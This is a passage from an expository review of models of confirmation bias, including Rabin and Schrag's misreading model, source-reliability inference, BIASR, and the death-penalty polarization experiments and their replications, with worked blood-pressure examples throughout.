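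This proof assumes that all signals are equally accurate. If the patient perceives two ordinary signals for "normal" and then a much stronger one for "high" that is 96% accurate, they are again 75% confident in "high". The observer can now work out the order of the signals from the patient's belief alone, and puts the probability of "high" at 87%. Rabin and Schrag consider such examples contrived and expect overconfidence to return once a person has received many signals of every strength.

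### When the favoured view is probably false

If the bias is severe, the observer may conclude that the patient's favoured hypothesis is more likely false than true, even without knowing the order of the signals. Rabin and Schrag call this "wrongness". For example, if a is 0.75, q is 0.95, and the patient has perceived four signals for "high" and three for "normal", the patient gives "high" a probability of 75%, while the observer gives it 39%. A patient this biased who has favoured "high" since the first signal would have perceived almost anything as support, so the later supporting signals add little information. The three signals for "normal", however, must all have been perceived correctly, because the bias would only have made such a patient misread signals for "normal" as signals for "high".

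If the patient instead perceived five signals for "high" and two for "normal", their confidence in "high" rises to 96%, but the observer's probability of "high" falls slightly, to 38%. This is because a patient with a five-to-two tally is more likely to have favoured "high" throughout. A patient with a four-to-three tally is more likely to have favoured "normal" for a while, and so to have perceived some of the "high" signals despite a bias towards "normal".

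Tallies this mixed are rare when the bias is so strong, because the patient reads nearly every signal as support. In the seven-signal example, the patient ends up with a probably false view in just over 0.5% of cases. Such views are much more common when the bias is milder and the signals are weaker. With a = 0.6 and q = 0.5, in about 27% of cases a person who has received 50 signals favours a hypothesis that the observer considers probably false. In 19% of cases the observer gives the opposite hypothesis a probability of at least two thirds, and in about 3% at least nine tenths.

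These percentages do not rise steadily with the bias. For the same signals, the 27% becomes 33% at q = 0.6, 27% at 0.7, 33% at 0.8 and 21% at 0.9. A stronger bias makes mixed tallies less common, but it also makes some of them count more heavily against the favoured view, and which effect is larger varies with q.

A biased person still favours the correct hypothesis more often than not. Rabin and Schrag prove that an observer who knows only which hypothesis the person favours will always favour it too.

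### Certainty about a false hypothesis

A person who updates correctly and receives unlimited signals becomes certain of the truth. For a biased person, we can track the lead, which is the number of perceived signals for the favoured view minus the number against it. Each new signal raises the lead by one with some probability y and lowers it by one otherwise. If the lead falls to zero, the person is back at even odds, reads the next signal correctly, and may change sides.

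Let r be the probability that a lead of one ever falls to zero. The next signal may remove the lead immediately, with probability 1 − y. Otherwise the lead grows to two, and it must then fall by one step on two separate occasions, which has probability r². Therefore

r = (1 − y) + y·r²

This equation has two solutions, r = 1 and r = (1 − y)/y. If y is at most 1/2, r is 1, and every lead eventually disappears. If y is more than 1/2, r is (1 − y)/y, and a lead may grow forever. The probability that a lead of m ever disappears is r^m.

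For someone who favours the false hypothesis, y is (1 − a) + qa. It exceeds 1/2 when

q > 1 − 1/(2a)

Above this threshold, a person who favours the false hypothesis perceives contrary signals less than half the time, although most of the real signals are contrary. Their belief therefore drifts toward certainty in the false hypothesis. Below the threshold, they always abandon the false hypothesis after adopting it, and eventually become certain of the true one. Fryer and colleagues derive the same threshold for the share of ambiguous signals. For the blood pressure readings that are right 69% of the time, the threshold for q is 28%.

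With a = 0.75 the threshold is 1/3, so a person with q = 0.5 can make a permanent mistake. While they favour the false hypothesis, y is 0.625 and r is 0.375/0.625, or 3/5, so a lead of one becomes permanent with probability 2/5. While they favour the true hypothesis, y is 0.875 and r is 1/7. Let P be the probability that someone at even odds eventually becomes certain of the false hypothesis. The first signal is misleading with probability 1/4. The person then either stays wrong forever, or returns to even odds and faces the probability P again. If the first signal is correct, the person can go permanently wrong only after returning to even odds. This gives

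P = 1/4 × (2/5 + 3/5 × P) + 3/4 × 1/7 × P

The solution is P = 7/52, or about 13%. The same calculation for other values gives the probabilities in this table.

| | a = 0.6 | a = 0.667 | a = 0.75 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for q | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| q = 0.25 | 17.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q = 0.33 | 25.9% | 12.3% | 0 | 0 |
| q = 0.5 | 33.7% | 23.8% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| q = 0.75 | 38.2% | 30.6% | 21.6% | 7.5% |

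If q is 1, the first signal determines the final belief, so the probability of permanent error is 1 − a. As the information in each signal approaches zero, this probability approaches one half for any positive q.

A person's certainty, even after unlimited evidence, is therefore surprisingly weak evidence that they are right. With a = 0.75 and q = 0.5, the observer puts the odds that the person is right at 45 to 7, or about 6.4 to 1. Two correctly read signals that agreed would give odds of 9 to 1. Rabin and Schrag use this result to argue that an investor may not want to pay a biased manager to gather more information.

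The person could discover that something is wrong by comparing the signals they perceive with what they should expect. Knowing that a is 0.75, they should expect about 75% of signals to support the true hypothesis. Someone stuck on the false hypothesis perceives only 62.5% of signals as supporting it, and someone settled on the true one perceives 87.5%. But people in the model never make this comparison, because they consider only the two hypotheses and assume under both that they read signals correctly.

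### Starting on the wrong side with weak signals

Rabin and Schrag treat a prior that favours the false hypothesis as if the person had already perceived some signals supporting it. If a = 0.551, each signal multiplies the odds by about 1.23. A prior of 0.6 on the false hypothesis gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which is equivalent to about two signals.

With q = 1/3, this person perceives support for the false hypothesis with probability 0.633, and r is 0.58. The two-signal head start disappears with probability 0.58², or 0.34. If it does, the person is back at even odds and still has a 37% chance of becoming certain of the false hypothesis. The total probability of becoming certain of it is therefore 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.37, or 79%. With signals of accuracy 0.6 and the same prior and q, the total is 51%.

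Rabin and Schrag prove that, for any positive q, weak enough signals make it almost certain that the person never gives up the false hypothesis. As a approaches 0.5, the threshold for q falls toward zero and the same prior becomes worth more and more signals. If a is 0.51, the threshold is 2% and a prior of 0.6 is worth about ten signals. Someone who misreads one contrary signal in ten will then stay wrong forever about 89% of the time. Rabin and Schrag question whether people pay attention to feedback this weak, and warn against reading too much into the result.

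### Simplifications

The model holds q constant however convinced the person is. Rabin and Schrag say it is reasonable to expect q to rise with conviction, and conjecture that their qualitative results would survive this change. *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (Bohren and Hauser, 2021) develops a general theory of learning from misinterpreted information that helps to check the conjecture. In this theory, whether someone can remain certain of a hypothesis depends on which signals they perceive when they are almost certain of it. If those signals fit the favoured hypothesis better than its rival, the certainty can last.

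Their criterion gives the same threshold when applied to this model. The favoured hypothesis predicts a share a of supporting signals, and the rival predicts 1 − a. These shares are equally far from 1/2, so the perceived signals fit the favoured hypothesis better when more than half of them support it. Whether permanent error is possible therefore depends on the value of q near certainty. Suppose a = 0.75 and someone misreads 10% of contrary signals when they have a slight preference, but 50% when they are nearly sure. This person can become permanently wrong, although a constant q of 10% would rule that out. The value of q at lower levels of conviction affects how often permanent error happens.

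The model also assumes that people misread contrary signals as supporting ones, when they might simply overlook them. Rabin and Schrag expect the same qualitative results in that case, but the numbers change. A person who favours the false hypothesis would perceive support with probability 1 − a and opposition with probability (1 − q)a, so the lead of that hypothesis would tend to grow only if q is more than 2 − 1/a, twice the original threshold. With a = 0.75 and q = 0.5, someone who misreads contrary signals is permanently wrong 13% of the time, while someone who overlooks them always finds the truth eventually.

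People in the model never reinterpret old signals, but someone who changes their mind sometimes decides that the signs were there all along. Roger Lagunoff suggested to Rabin and Schrag a model in which people reinterpret all past signals to fit their current view. They say this change would increase overconfidence and remove the underconfidence of people who recently changed their minds, because those people would reinterpret the old evidence too. Rabin and Schrag doubt that people reinterpret past evidence this thoroughly, but found no psychological evidence either way.

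Later papers extend the model in other ways. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) allows any number of hypotheses and proves that even a small chance of misreading a signal leaves a person open to exploitation. In *A collective opinion formation model under Bayesian updating and confirmation bias* (2013), people receive their signals from one another.

### Path dependence

A person who always discounts high readings reaches the same final estimate whatever they believed at first, so an observer who knew how strongly the person discounts them could correct that estimate by adding back the bias.

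In Rabin and Schrag's model, two patients with the same blood pressure, the same accuracy and the same q can become certain of opposite conclusions, even though neither prefers one conclusion to the other. Which conclusion each patient reaches depends on the early signals. With a = 0.75 and q = 0.5, a patient whose first signal is misleading has a 48% chance of becoming certain of the false hypothesis, compared with 2% for a patient whose first signal is correct. Once a patient has a lead of five for the truth, a misleading signal makes almost no difference.

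Bohren and Hauser call this path-dependent learning, meaning that more than one final belief is possible. They distinguish it from incorrect learning, in which beliefs converge to the wrong answer, and from cyclical learning, in which beliefs never settle. Path dependence makes it harder for an observer to correct for the bias, because knowing that a person has it isn't enough to tell whether their final belief is wrong, or in which direction.

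Fryer and colleagues show that the same signals can have opposite effects in a different order. In their example, each clear signal is right two thirds of the time, so it doubles or halves the odds. A person receives three clear signals for "high", two for "normal" and five ambiguous ones. Suppose that they start with a 60% belief in "high" and the signals arrive in this order:

high, ambiguous, ambiguous, normal, high, ambiguous, high, ambiguous, ambiguous, normal

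The person reads all five ambiguous signals as "high" and ends with a belief of 99%. If the two "normal" signals come first, followed by the five ambiguous ones and then the three "high" ones, the person reads every ambiguous signal as "normal" and ends at 9%. Ambiguous signals are equally common under both hypotheses, so someone who updated correctly and remembered that they were ambiguous would ignore them and end at 75% in either order.

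Different priors, like different orders, can lead people to opposite conclusions from the same signals. With the signals in the original order, a person who starts 75% confident in "high" ends at 99.5%, while a person who starts at 25% ends at 2%. Correct updaters with the same priors would have moved to 86% and 40%, both becoming more confident in "high" and ending slightly closer together.

### Misreading a quantity

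Rabin and Schrag's signals have only two values, so misreading one means mistaking it for the other, but a blood pressure reading can be misread by any amount. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) adapts the model to quantities for an experiment on how officials respond to research results. In this version, a person who observes Y perceives Y + γ, where γ is a constant, and then updates correctly on the perceived value. Vivalt and Coville treat larger values as good news and make γ positive, so a patient who hopes for low blood pressure would subtract γ instead.

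Suppose this patient reads every value 5 mm Hg too low and has the ordinary prior, centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. A reading of 140 looks like 135 and moves the estimate to 123, whereas a correct updater would move to 124. A reading of 100 looks like 95 and moves the estimate to 115 instead of 116. To someone who knows the real readings, the patient seems to give the high reading a weight of 0.15 and the low one a weight of 0.25, although the correct weight for both is 0.2.

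After one pair of readings, shifting every reading down looks like directional discounting, but the two mistakes have different consequences. Less noisy readings reduce the lasting bias of a patient who discounts, but a patient who shifts every reading down by 5 settles 5 below the truth however noisy the readings are. The shifted readings vary just as much as the real ones, so this patient's perceived variance is correct. If the first estimate is 120 and the next reading is also 120, this patient lowers the estimate to 119, while a patient who discounts high readings stays at 120.

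Vivalt and Coville's shift is always toward good news, so it is wishful updating, and the lasting bias is the same whatever path the person's estimates take. If the person's current view determines the direction of the shift, a first opinion can become permanent. The same can happen when the current view determines which evidence the person discounts. Suppose that the true average is 140, and that a patient reads every value as γ lower than it is while their estimate is below 135, and as γ higher than it is while their estimate is above 135.

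If γ is 8, a patient's estimate that starts at 120 drifts toward 132 and almost always stays on the wrong side of 135. If γ is 3, the estimate drifts toward 137 and crosses 135. The patient can stay permanently wrong about which side of 135 the pressure is on only if γ is more than 5, the distance from the true pressure to 135. As with the threshold for q, it takes a stronger bias to outweigh clearer evidence.

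A patient might also pull each reading toward their current estimate, moving it more the further away it is. Fryer and colleagues model this for normally distributed readings. The person first replaces a reading with a weighted average of that reading and their current estimate, using the weights Bayes' rule would give them. They then update on this average as if it were the original reading, so the current estimate counts twice.

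In the running example, the patient starts at 120 with a prior worth four readings, so the correct weight for the first reading is 1/5. The patient interprets a reading of 140 as 124, then moves a fifth of the way from 120 to 124, arriving at 120.8. The next reading closes only 1/36 of the remaining gap to 140, and the one after that 1/49. These fractions shrink so quickly that, with readings that average 140, the patient settles at about 124. In general, unlimited readings move such a person, on average, only as far as a single reading would move a correct updater.

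Unlike a patient who discounts high readings, this patient has an estimate that the prior affects permanently. Someone who starts at 160 settles at about 156. A more confident patient, whose prior is worth 25 readings, starts at 120 and settles at about 120.8. Early readings also have more weight in the final estimate than later ones, which is true primacy. With the ordinary prior, the first reading has a final weight of 1/30 and the hundredth has a weight of about 1/11,000. All these patients become more certain as readings accumulate, because they count each interpreted reading as a full one.

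Fryer and colleagues prove that the final estimate is wrong with probability one, but that the error shrinks as the readings become more accurate. If the noise in the example were 5 mm Hg, the prior would carry as much weight as one reading and the patient's estimate would settle at about 130. With a noise of 2 mm Hg, it would settle at about 137.

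## When doubting contrary evidence is reasonable

In Rabin and Schrag's model, the outside observer can call the patient overconfident because the observer knows how accurate the signals are. Most people have to judge how accurate their sources are, and one sensible clue is how plausible a source's reports are. *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* (Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hearing from someone that Elvis Presley is outside. Few listeners would believe it, and most would trust the speaker less afterwards. Some of what looks like confirmation bias is this kind of inference about a source's accuracy.

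### Judging the source and the claim together

Suppose a patient thinks their blood pressure is normal with probability 0.8, and measures it on a pharmacy machine that they think works with probability 0.7. A working machine shows the correct result, "normal" or "high", 90% of the time, and a broken one shows either result at random. If the machine shows "high", there are four possibilities, since the patient's blood pressure may be normal or high and the machine may be working or broken.

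| | Normal, works | Normal, broken | High, works | High, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Chance of showing "high" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.056 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.030 |

The products sum to 0.332. The two cases with normal pressure contribute 0.176 of this, so the patient's belief in normal pressure falls to 0.53. The two cases with a working machine contribute 0.182, so trust in the machine falls to 0.55. If the machine had shown "normal", that belief would have risen to 0.93 and trust to 0.78.

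The patient gives both results the same weight, even though they think better of the machine when it agrees with them than when it doesn't, which would look to an onlooker like what psychologists call biased evaluation. Before the measurement, the patient expects the machine to be right 78% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5), so either result changes the odds by a factor of 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5, whatever the patient believes about their own blood pressure. Odds of 4 to 1 become about 14 to 1 if the result agrees with the patient and about 1.1 to 1 if it doesn't.

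Doubt of this kind cannot protect a belief for long against independent evidence. Three "high" results from machines in three different pharmacies would lower the probability of normal blood pressure from 0.8 to 0.08. Three from the same machine would lower it only to 0.22, since a single fault could explain them all.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) bases a model of the news on the same inference. Readers who are unsure how good a news outlet is will think better of it when its reports match what they expected. Outlets that want a reputation for quality therefore slant their reports toward their customers' existing beliefs. This makes the evidence readers receive worse, even though each reader reasons correctly, and it can leave everyone in the market worse off. The model predicts less slant where readers also get independent evidence about what happened.

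### Polarization without a mistake

If two people agree on how reliable some evidence is and disagree only about a single hypothesis, the evidence must move both of them in the same direction. Jern, Chang and Kemp showed in 2014 that this need not hold when the evidence also bears on a second belief. Pilgrim and colleagues describe that work as identifying a family of belief structures in which people who update correctly can move apart. In one of Jern, Chang and Kemp's examples, a supporter of capital punishment who thinks that expert opinion leans unfairly against it can explain away a critical study as a product of that lean and treat a favourable study as strong evidence. An opponent who suspects the opposite lean can do the reverse.

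The pharmacy machines can produce the same result. One patient puts the probability that their pressure is normal at 0.8, and trusts machine A at 0.5 and machine B at 0.9. A second patient puts that probability at 0.2, and trusts A at 0.9 and B at 0.5. Both see A show "high" and B show "normal". The first patient's belief in normal pressure rises to 0.91 and the second's falls to 0.09, though neither has made an error.

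The two patients must disagree about the machines as well as about the pressure. Henderson and Gebharter reached this conclusion in 2021 for sources whose reliability is uncertain. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), results in the wider literature similarly indicate that people who update correctly polarize only if they are also uncertain about something other than the question that divides them. The defence therefore depends on why the patients trust the machines differently.

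### Is the bias an advantage?

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* gives a broader defence in two parts. The part on interpretation concerns what Dorje Brody, one of its authors, calls a "tenacious Bayesian", someone who updates correctly from a very strong prior. In one simulation with five options, someone starts out 90% confident in the second option, and their belief hardly changes for a long while even though noisy evidence keeps favouring the fourth. In another, one person starts out 96% confident in the second option and another is equally confident in the fourth, when the third is correct. Their beliefs can move further apart for a time. Brody and his co-authors argue that the best-known polarization experiment, on capital punishment, is therefore consistent with Bayes' rule.

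Evidence for the middle option also counts against the two options at the ends, and each person shifts most of the probability those options lose to their own favourite. Suppose that, compared with the second and fourth options, the early evidence is 1.2 times as likely under the middle option and 0.6 times as likely under the end options. Both people then go from 96% to 96.6% sure of their own favourite. The effect is small and reverses as evidence accumulates. It cannot happen when the question has only two possible answers and both people interpret the evidence the same way.

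The other part of the defence concerns how people search for evidence. A person is choosing between two hypotheses and can pick a newspaper with any degree of slant. The paper shows that someone at 50% minimises the chance of a wrong conclusion by picking a neutral newspaper. The surer the person is of one hypothesis, the further the best newspaper leans toward it. Someone who always chooses this way needs to remember only the latest report, because the earlier ones have already influenced the choice of newspaper. Their chance of error falls exponentially with the number of reports.

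These results rest on a mathematical framework borrowed from quantum theory, in which reading two newspapers in the opposite order would leave the person with a different belief. The gain in accuracy is also smaller than it sounds. Under standard hypothesis testing theory, the error of a reader who always bought the neutral newspaper would also fall exponentially, but at half the rate, so they would need about twice as many reports. Brody and his co-authors also assume that every source is genuine, meaning that it carries a true signal plus unbiased noise, so the question of whether to trust a source doesn't arise in their model. They warn that deceptive sources could exploit the same habit.

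### A shortcut that turns doubt into bias

A person who judges a source and a claim together has to remember how the two judgments depend on each other. After the machine shows "high", the patient's trust in it is 0.32 if their pressure is normal and 0.81 if it is high. The single figure of 0.55 is an average of the two. Pilgrim and colleagues propose that people store only the averages, in a model they call BIASR (Bayesian updating with an independence approximation and source reliability). In this model, people correctly update belief and trust together after each report, but then forget the connection and treat the two as independent when the next report arrives.

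The argument for the shortcut is that full memory is impossible. To store how 300 yes-or-no beliefs all depend on one another, a person would need about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Storing the beliefs separately takes only 600 numbers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that people probably keep some of the connections. Their account depends on people losing the connection between a belief and its source, and they cite evidence that people often remember a claim but misremember where they heard it. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* raises the objection that people may treat belief and reliability as independent only in some situations.

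The shortcut doesn't affect the first report from a source, but it does affect the second. Suppose machine A shows "high" twice, then machine B shows "normal" twice, and patients start with a trust of 0.7 in each machine. The evidence is balanced, so a correct updater ends where they started. A patient who uses the shortcut and starts with a probability of 0.8 that their pressure is normal ends at 0.82, while one who starts at 0.2 ends at 0.09. Their beliefs move apart even though they started with the same trust in both machines, which could never happen with correct updaters.

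The second patient moves further because the results that supported their belief came first. They are already 98% sure of high pressure when machine B's first result contradicts that belief, and this result cuts their trust in B from 0.7 to 0.35. A patient who starts at 0.5 ends 64% sure of high pressure, so the shortcut also produces a primacy effect.

It doesn't always protect the existing view. After two "high" results from one machine, the patient who started at 0.8 is at 0.31, lower than the correct 0.34. Pilgrim and colleagues simulate a weaker source, which is right 75% of the time if reliable, and set initial trust at 0.5. With those values, though, the person's belief in the existing view ends up too high whether the reports contradict it or support it. It is 0.44 instead of 0.41 after four contrary reports, and 0.98 instead of 0.96 after four supporting ones.

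The model predicts that the bias should shrink when people consider all the evidence at once. Pilgrim and colleagues found two earlier experiments relevant to this prediction. One of them, Redlawsk (2002), simulated a presidential election. Participants who formed impressions as they went along liked their preferred candidate more after reading negative information, while those who had to memorise the information liked the candidate less. To reproduce the increase in liking, Pilgrim and colleagues had to assume that unreliable sources are right only 35% of the time, so that a report from a distrusted source counts as evidence for the opposite. But the memorisers also knew that they would have to justify their choice, which may have made them more careful.

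In the other experiment, Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) described two restaurants and presented one restaurant's most attractive feature first. Participants preferred that restaurant when the features appeared one by one, but not when they saw each restaurant's features together on a page. This result fits BIASR, but it fits equally well with Carlson and colleagues' explanation that an early preference distorts how people read later information.

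### Distrusting a source that deserves trust

*Belief Updating Without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models a person who is told how accurate a source is but doesn't fully believe it. The person also considers an alternative theory of how the reports arise, and applies Bayes' rule to a mixture of the stated theory and the alternative. Their belief after a report is an average of the beliefs that the two theories would justify, weighted by their trust in each after the report. For the patient who sees "high", a working machine would justify a belief in normal pressure of 0.31, and a broken one would leave it at 0.8. The patient's trust that the machine works is now 0.55, so the average is 0.55 × 0.31 + 0.45 × 0.8, or 0.53 as before.

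Trust falls after a report that the alternative theory explains better, so rare reports arouse more suspicion. In Noor and Yang's example, someone gets a text message from a sibling's number asking for money. The message is probably genuine if the sibling often texts, but a scam becomes a better explanation if the sibling almost never does, even though a genuine message would be equally good evidence of need in either case. In an experiment they cite, participants updated less on signals that were rarer under both hypotheses.

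When people update correctly and know how accurate a source is, their average belief after a report, over all the reports that might arrive, equals their belief beforehand. Noor and Yang classify departures from this equality for two hypotheses and two possible reports, assuming that distrust never makes a person move the wrong way. There are three kinds of departure. The kind depends only on how the source compares with the alternative theory, and the amount of trust affects only the size.

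If the source is more accurate than the alternative theory implies, people with strong views become more certain on average. Suppose the pharmacy machine works. The patient who starts at 0.8 will see "normal" 74% of the time and "high" 26% of the time, and their average belief afterwards is 0.83. A patient who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.17 on average. If the source is less accurate than the alternative theory implies, people with strong views become less certain on average. Someone who starts at 0.8 and treats a machine as right 78% of the time, when it is right only 60% of the time, ends at 0.76 on average.

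In the remaining case, everyone drifts toward the same hypothesis. Noor and Yang's example is a student who underestimates how lenient an adviser is. Suppose the adviser praises 90% of strong work and 50% of mediocre work, but the student assumes 80% and 30%. A student who starts 20% sure of being strong ends at 26% on average, and one who starts at 80% ends at 85%.

The drift toward certainty is less of a fault than it looks. The patient in the example trusts machines at 0.7. If 70% of pharmacy machines do work, the patient's average belief across all machines stays at 0.8, because it falls to 0.73 with the broken ones and rises to 0.83 with the working ones. A researcher who tests people only with genuine evidence would see just the working machines and find a confirmation bias in someone whose level of trust was right.

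Doubting contrary evidence is harder to defend when the evidence is mixed. Noor and Yang prove that when people share the same trust and the same alternative theory, a pair of conflicting reports either moves all of them in the same direction or moves nobody. Balanced evidence can strengthen two opposite views only if the people who hold them also have different alternative theories, so that each side suspects the sources of a different fault.

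### Ignoring weak evidence

People can also end up with one-sided evidence without distrusting anyone. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, models people who keep a running tally between two theories, with perhaps five levels. Each piece of evidence they notice moves the tally one step, whether the evidence is strong or weak. With so few levels, weak evidence mostly moves the tally at random. Compte proves that ignoring the weakest evidence improves decisions on every problem where the tally tends to lean toward the true theory.

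The habit misleads on other problems. Compte's example is the belief that more babies arrive at full moon. Suppose a maternity ward averages ten births a day and has staff for twelve. One theory is that a full moon raises births by 20%, and the other is that it has no effect. A full-moon day over capacity is 1.4 to 4.4 times as likely under the first theory, depending on the number of births (up to eight too many). The strongest evidence for the second theory is a full-moon day within capacity, which is only 1.31 times as likely under it. A nurse who ignores evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1.4 will therefore count only the over-capacity days, and come to believe in the effect whether or not it exists.

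The evidence the nurse ignores would have been enough to settle the question. With three full-moon days a month and no real effect, a typical year has about 29 quiet full-moon days and 8 busy ones. The quiet days divide the odds of a lunar effect by about 2,500 and the busy days multiply them by about 120, so the nurse's odds should end the year about 20 times lower than they started.

Lowering the threshold would not fix the tally, because the tally counts pieces of evidence without weighing them. If the nurse ignored only the weakest evidence, weak evidence against the effect would be so common that the tally would lean against it even if the effect were real. If the nurse ignored nothing, the tally would lean toward the effect even if there were none, because the most common kind of day, a quiet one without a full moon, counts very slightly in its favour. Compte suggests processing the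 evidence in large batches instead, because a year's records taken together usually point strongly to the truth, and a rough tally is then good enough. A person who knew which evidence they had ignored would also avoid this error, since a record that looks the same under both theories is no evidence for either.

This account does not depend on what the nurse believed or wanted at first. Someone who started out sceptical would drift toward the same belief, so the bias comes from the problem and the way the nurse keeps the record.

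### Counting the same belief twice

In a passage that Pilgrim and colleagues quote, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who ran the 1979 capital punishment experiment, faulted their students for a "readiness to use evidence already processed in a biased manner" to support the belief that had justified the processing. They did not blame the students for judging studies by what they already believed.

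In the pharmacy example, the "high" result lowers the patient's trust in the machine from 0.7 to 0.55 because the patient thinks their pressure is normal. Suppose the patient then uses 0.55 to decide how much that same result should count. The result now changes the odds by a factor of 2.6 instead of 3.5, and belief in normal pressure falls to 0.61 instead of 0.53. That belief counts twice, once as the prior and once through the doubt it created. A "normal" result raises trust to 0.78, and if the patient reuses that figure, the result counts for more than it should.

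The table compares this patient with someone who updates correctly and someone who uses the BIASR shortcut. All three start at 0.8 and trust each machine at 0.7.

| Results | Correct updating | BIASR shortcut | Double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "high" | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| One "normal" | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| "High" from A, "normal" from B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Two "high" from A, two "normal" from B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

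A single contradictory pair of results makes the double counter more confident. A double counter who starts at 0.2 and sees the same pair ends at 0.10, so the two patients polarize. Gerber and Green formalised this pattern in 1999 by multiplying the strength of unwelcome evidence by a factor below one. Their example is a politician's supporters, who discount signs of corruption.

The lower trust, 0.55, is right for judging a reading that the patient's brother takes of his own pressure on the same machine. People can also reasonably weigh evidence unequally if their trust comes from other evidence. The patients who trusted A and B differently were right to do so if, for instance, they had checked the machines against readings at a clinic. But if they trusted a machine because its readings had already matched what they believed about their pressure, they were counting that match twice.

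Among the earlier models, discounting by distance alone passes this test most easily, because people can know in advance that instruments sometimes give wild readings. Similarly, a reader who knows that published studies often understate their errors may widen the reported error margins, as long as they do so whichever way the results point.

Some forms of directional discounting can be reasonable too. A patient who believes the noise is asymmetric applies Bayes' rule once, and the direction of their distrust doesn't depend on their current estimate. The log-gamma model works this way. So does a constant variance ratio, if the patient believes that errors above the true value have k times the variance of errors below it. If the cuff does tend to read high, this patient is right to settle below the average reading. The patients in the examples were wrong about the cuff, and could have found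 that out by testing it. Exponential weights can't be defended this way, because they don't correspond to any distribution of readings that the patient could believe in.

Doubting contrary evidence stops being reasonable when which evidence a person doubts depends on their current view. A patient who distrusts high readings while their estimate is below 135, and low ones while it is above, uses the estimate to discard the readings that would change it. Rabin and Schrag's patients make the same mistake, and so do the people in Fryer and colleagues' model, who count their own guesses about ambiguous signals as new evidence. Vivalt and Coville's constant shift is the same whatever the person believes, so it involves no double counting. It is reasonable only if the source exaggerates by that amount, and otherwise it is a misreading.

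The error in BIASR is milder. The patient's doubts about the machine partly reflect their own belief, but they forget this and then treat the doubts as independent. In Noor and Yang's model, people's distrust is reasonable as long as it has some basis apart from the question at issue. Compte's nurse never uses a belief to weigh evidence, and errs only by treating an edited record as complete.

Rating a contrary study lower than a supporting one is not enough to show a mistake, because people who update correctly do it too. A person shows double counting when they become more confident in their view after seeing equally strong evidence for and against it from sources they trusted equally beforehand.

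## Measuring the bias in people

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, tested how people respond to evidence on both sides of the death penalty debate. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views, half of them supporters and half opponents. Each student then read about two studies the researchers had invented, one reporting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither result always came with the better method.

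The students read about each study in two stages. The first card gave only the result, and they rated how much it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. The second card described the method and what critics had said about it. The students then rated how convincing the study was, wrote an essay explaining their answers, and rated the change in their views again. In the table, a positive change means more belief in deterrence.

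| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Change after the bare result: deterrence | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Change after the bare result: no deterrence | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Change after method and criticisms: deterrence | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Change after method and criticisms: no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |

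After reading only the results, both groups shifted their beliefs in the direction of the evidence, but about twice as far when it supported their existing view. This is confirmation bias in the strict sense. After reading the methods and criticisms as well, supporters reported that even the study against deterrence had strengthened their belief in it, and opponents reported that even the study in favor of deterrence had strengthened their disbelief. Lord and colleagues concluded that the mixed evidence had polarized the students.

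Rating contrary studies low is not in itself a mistake, and the choice of students also makes the polarization harder to interpret. People who update correctly can move apart only if they disagree about the research as well as about deterrence. The two groups did disagree about both, because Lord and colleagues chose the students partly for their belief that existing research supported their side.

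### What people say about their own change

Another weakness of the evidence for polarization is that the students rated their own change. To do this accurately, they had to remember their earlier view and compare it with their present one. A student who has just written an essay attacking a study may rate something else, such as how strongly they now feel.

Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in four studies when people reported how their own views on capital punishment had changed, as a 1979 study had. But according to Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, no replication that measured views before and after the evidence and took the difference had found it. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) separated people who went from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who began neutral and formed a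 view. It found that real polarization after mixed evidence does happen, but not often.

Guess and Coppock (2020) also repeated the original experiment online with 118 people, 50 supporters and 68 opponents, and got matching results. Supporters found the study for deterrence more convincing by 4.1 points, opponents found it less convincing by 2.2, and both groups reported moving further toward their own side, by 2.6 and 3.1 points. Guess and Coppock think that the 1979 findings are perfectly repeatable but that the conclusion is wrong, mainly because the experiment had no control group. Everyone saw the same mixed evidence, so the researchers could not tell what effect any of it had. In their own version, Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received,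 on both the self-rated and the direct measures of change.

In their largest experiment, 2,122 Americans saw graphs favouring gun control, graphs opposing it, or nothing, in June 2016, days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Guess and Coppock looked for backlash, which they define as movement against the evidence, and found none in either camp. An average can hide a minority who do backlash, but such a minority would also make opinions more spread out among people who saw evidence than among people who saw none, and the spread was about the same. Guess and Coppock do not rule out backlash. Their review includes an experiment, later replicated, in which correcting a myth about vaccines made hesitant people less willing to vaccinate, and 36 attempts to provoke backlash by correcting political misperceptions, only one of which succeeded.

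None of this rules out the milder bias in most of the models. A person who discounts high blood pressure readings still raises their estimate after a high reading, but by 2 mm Hg instead of the 4 they should. Testing for that bias requires comparing the sizes of two changes in belief, but opinions about the death penalty have no natural unit.

### Estimates of future warming

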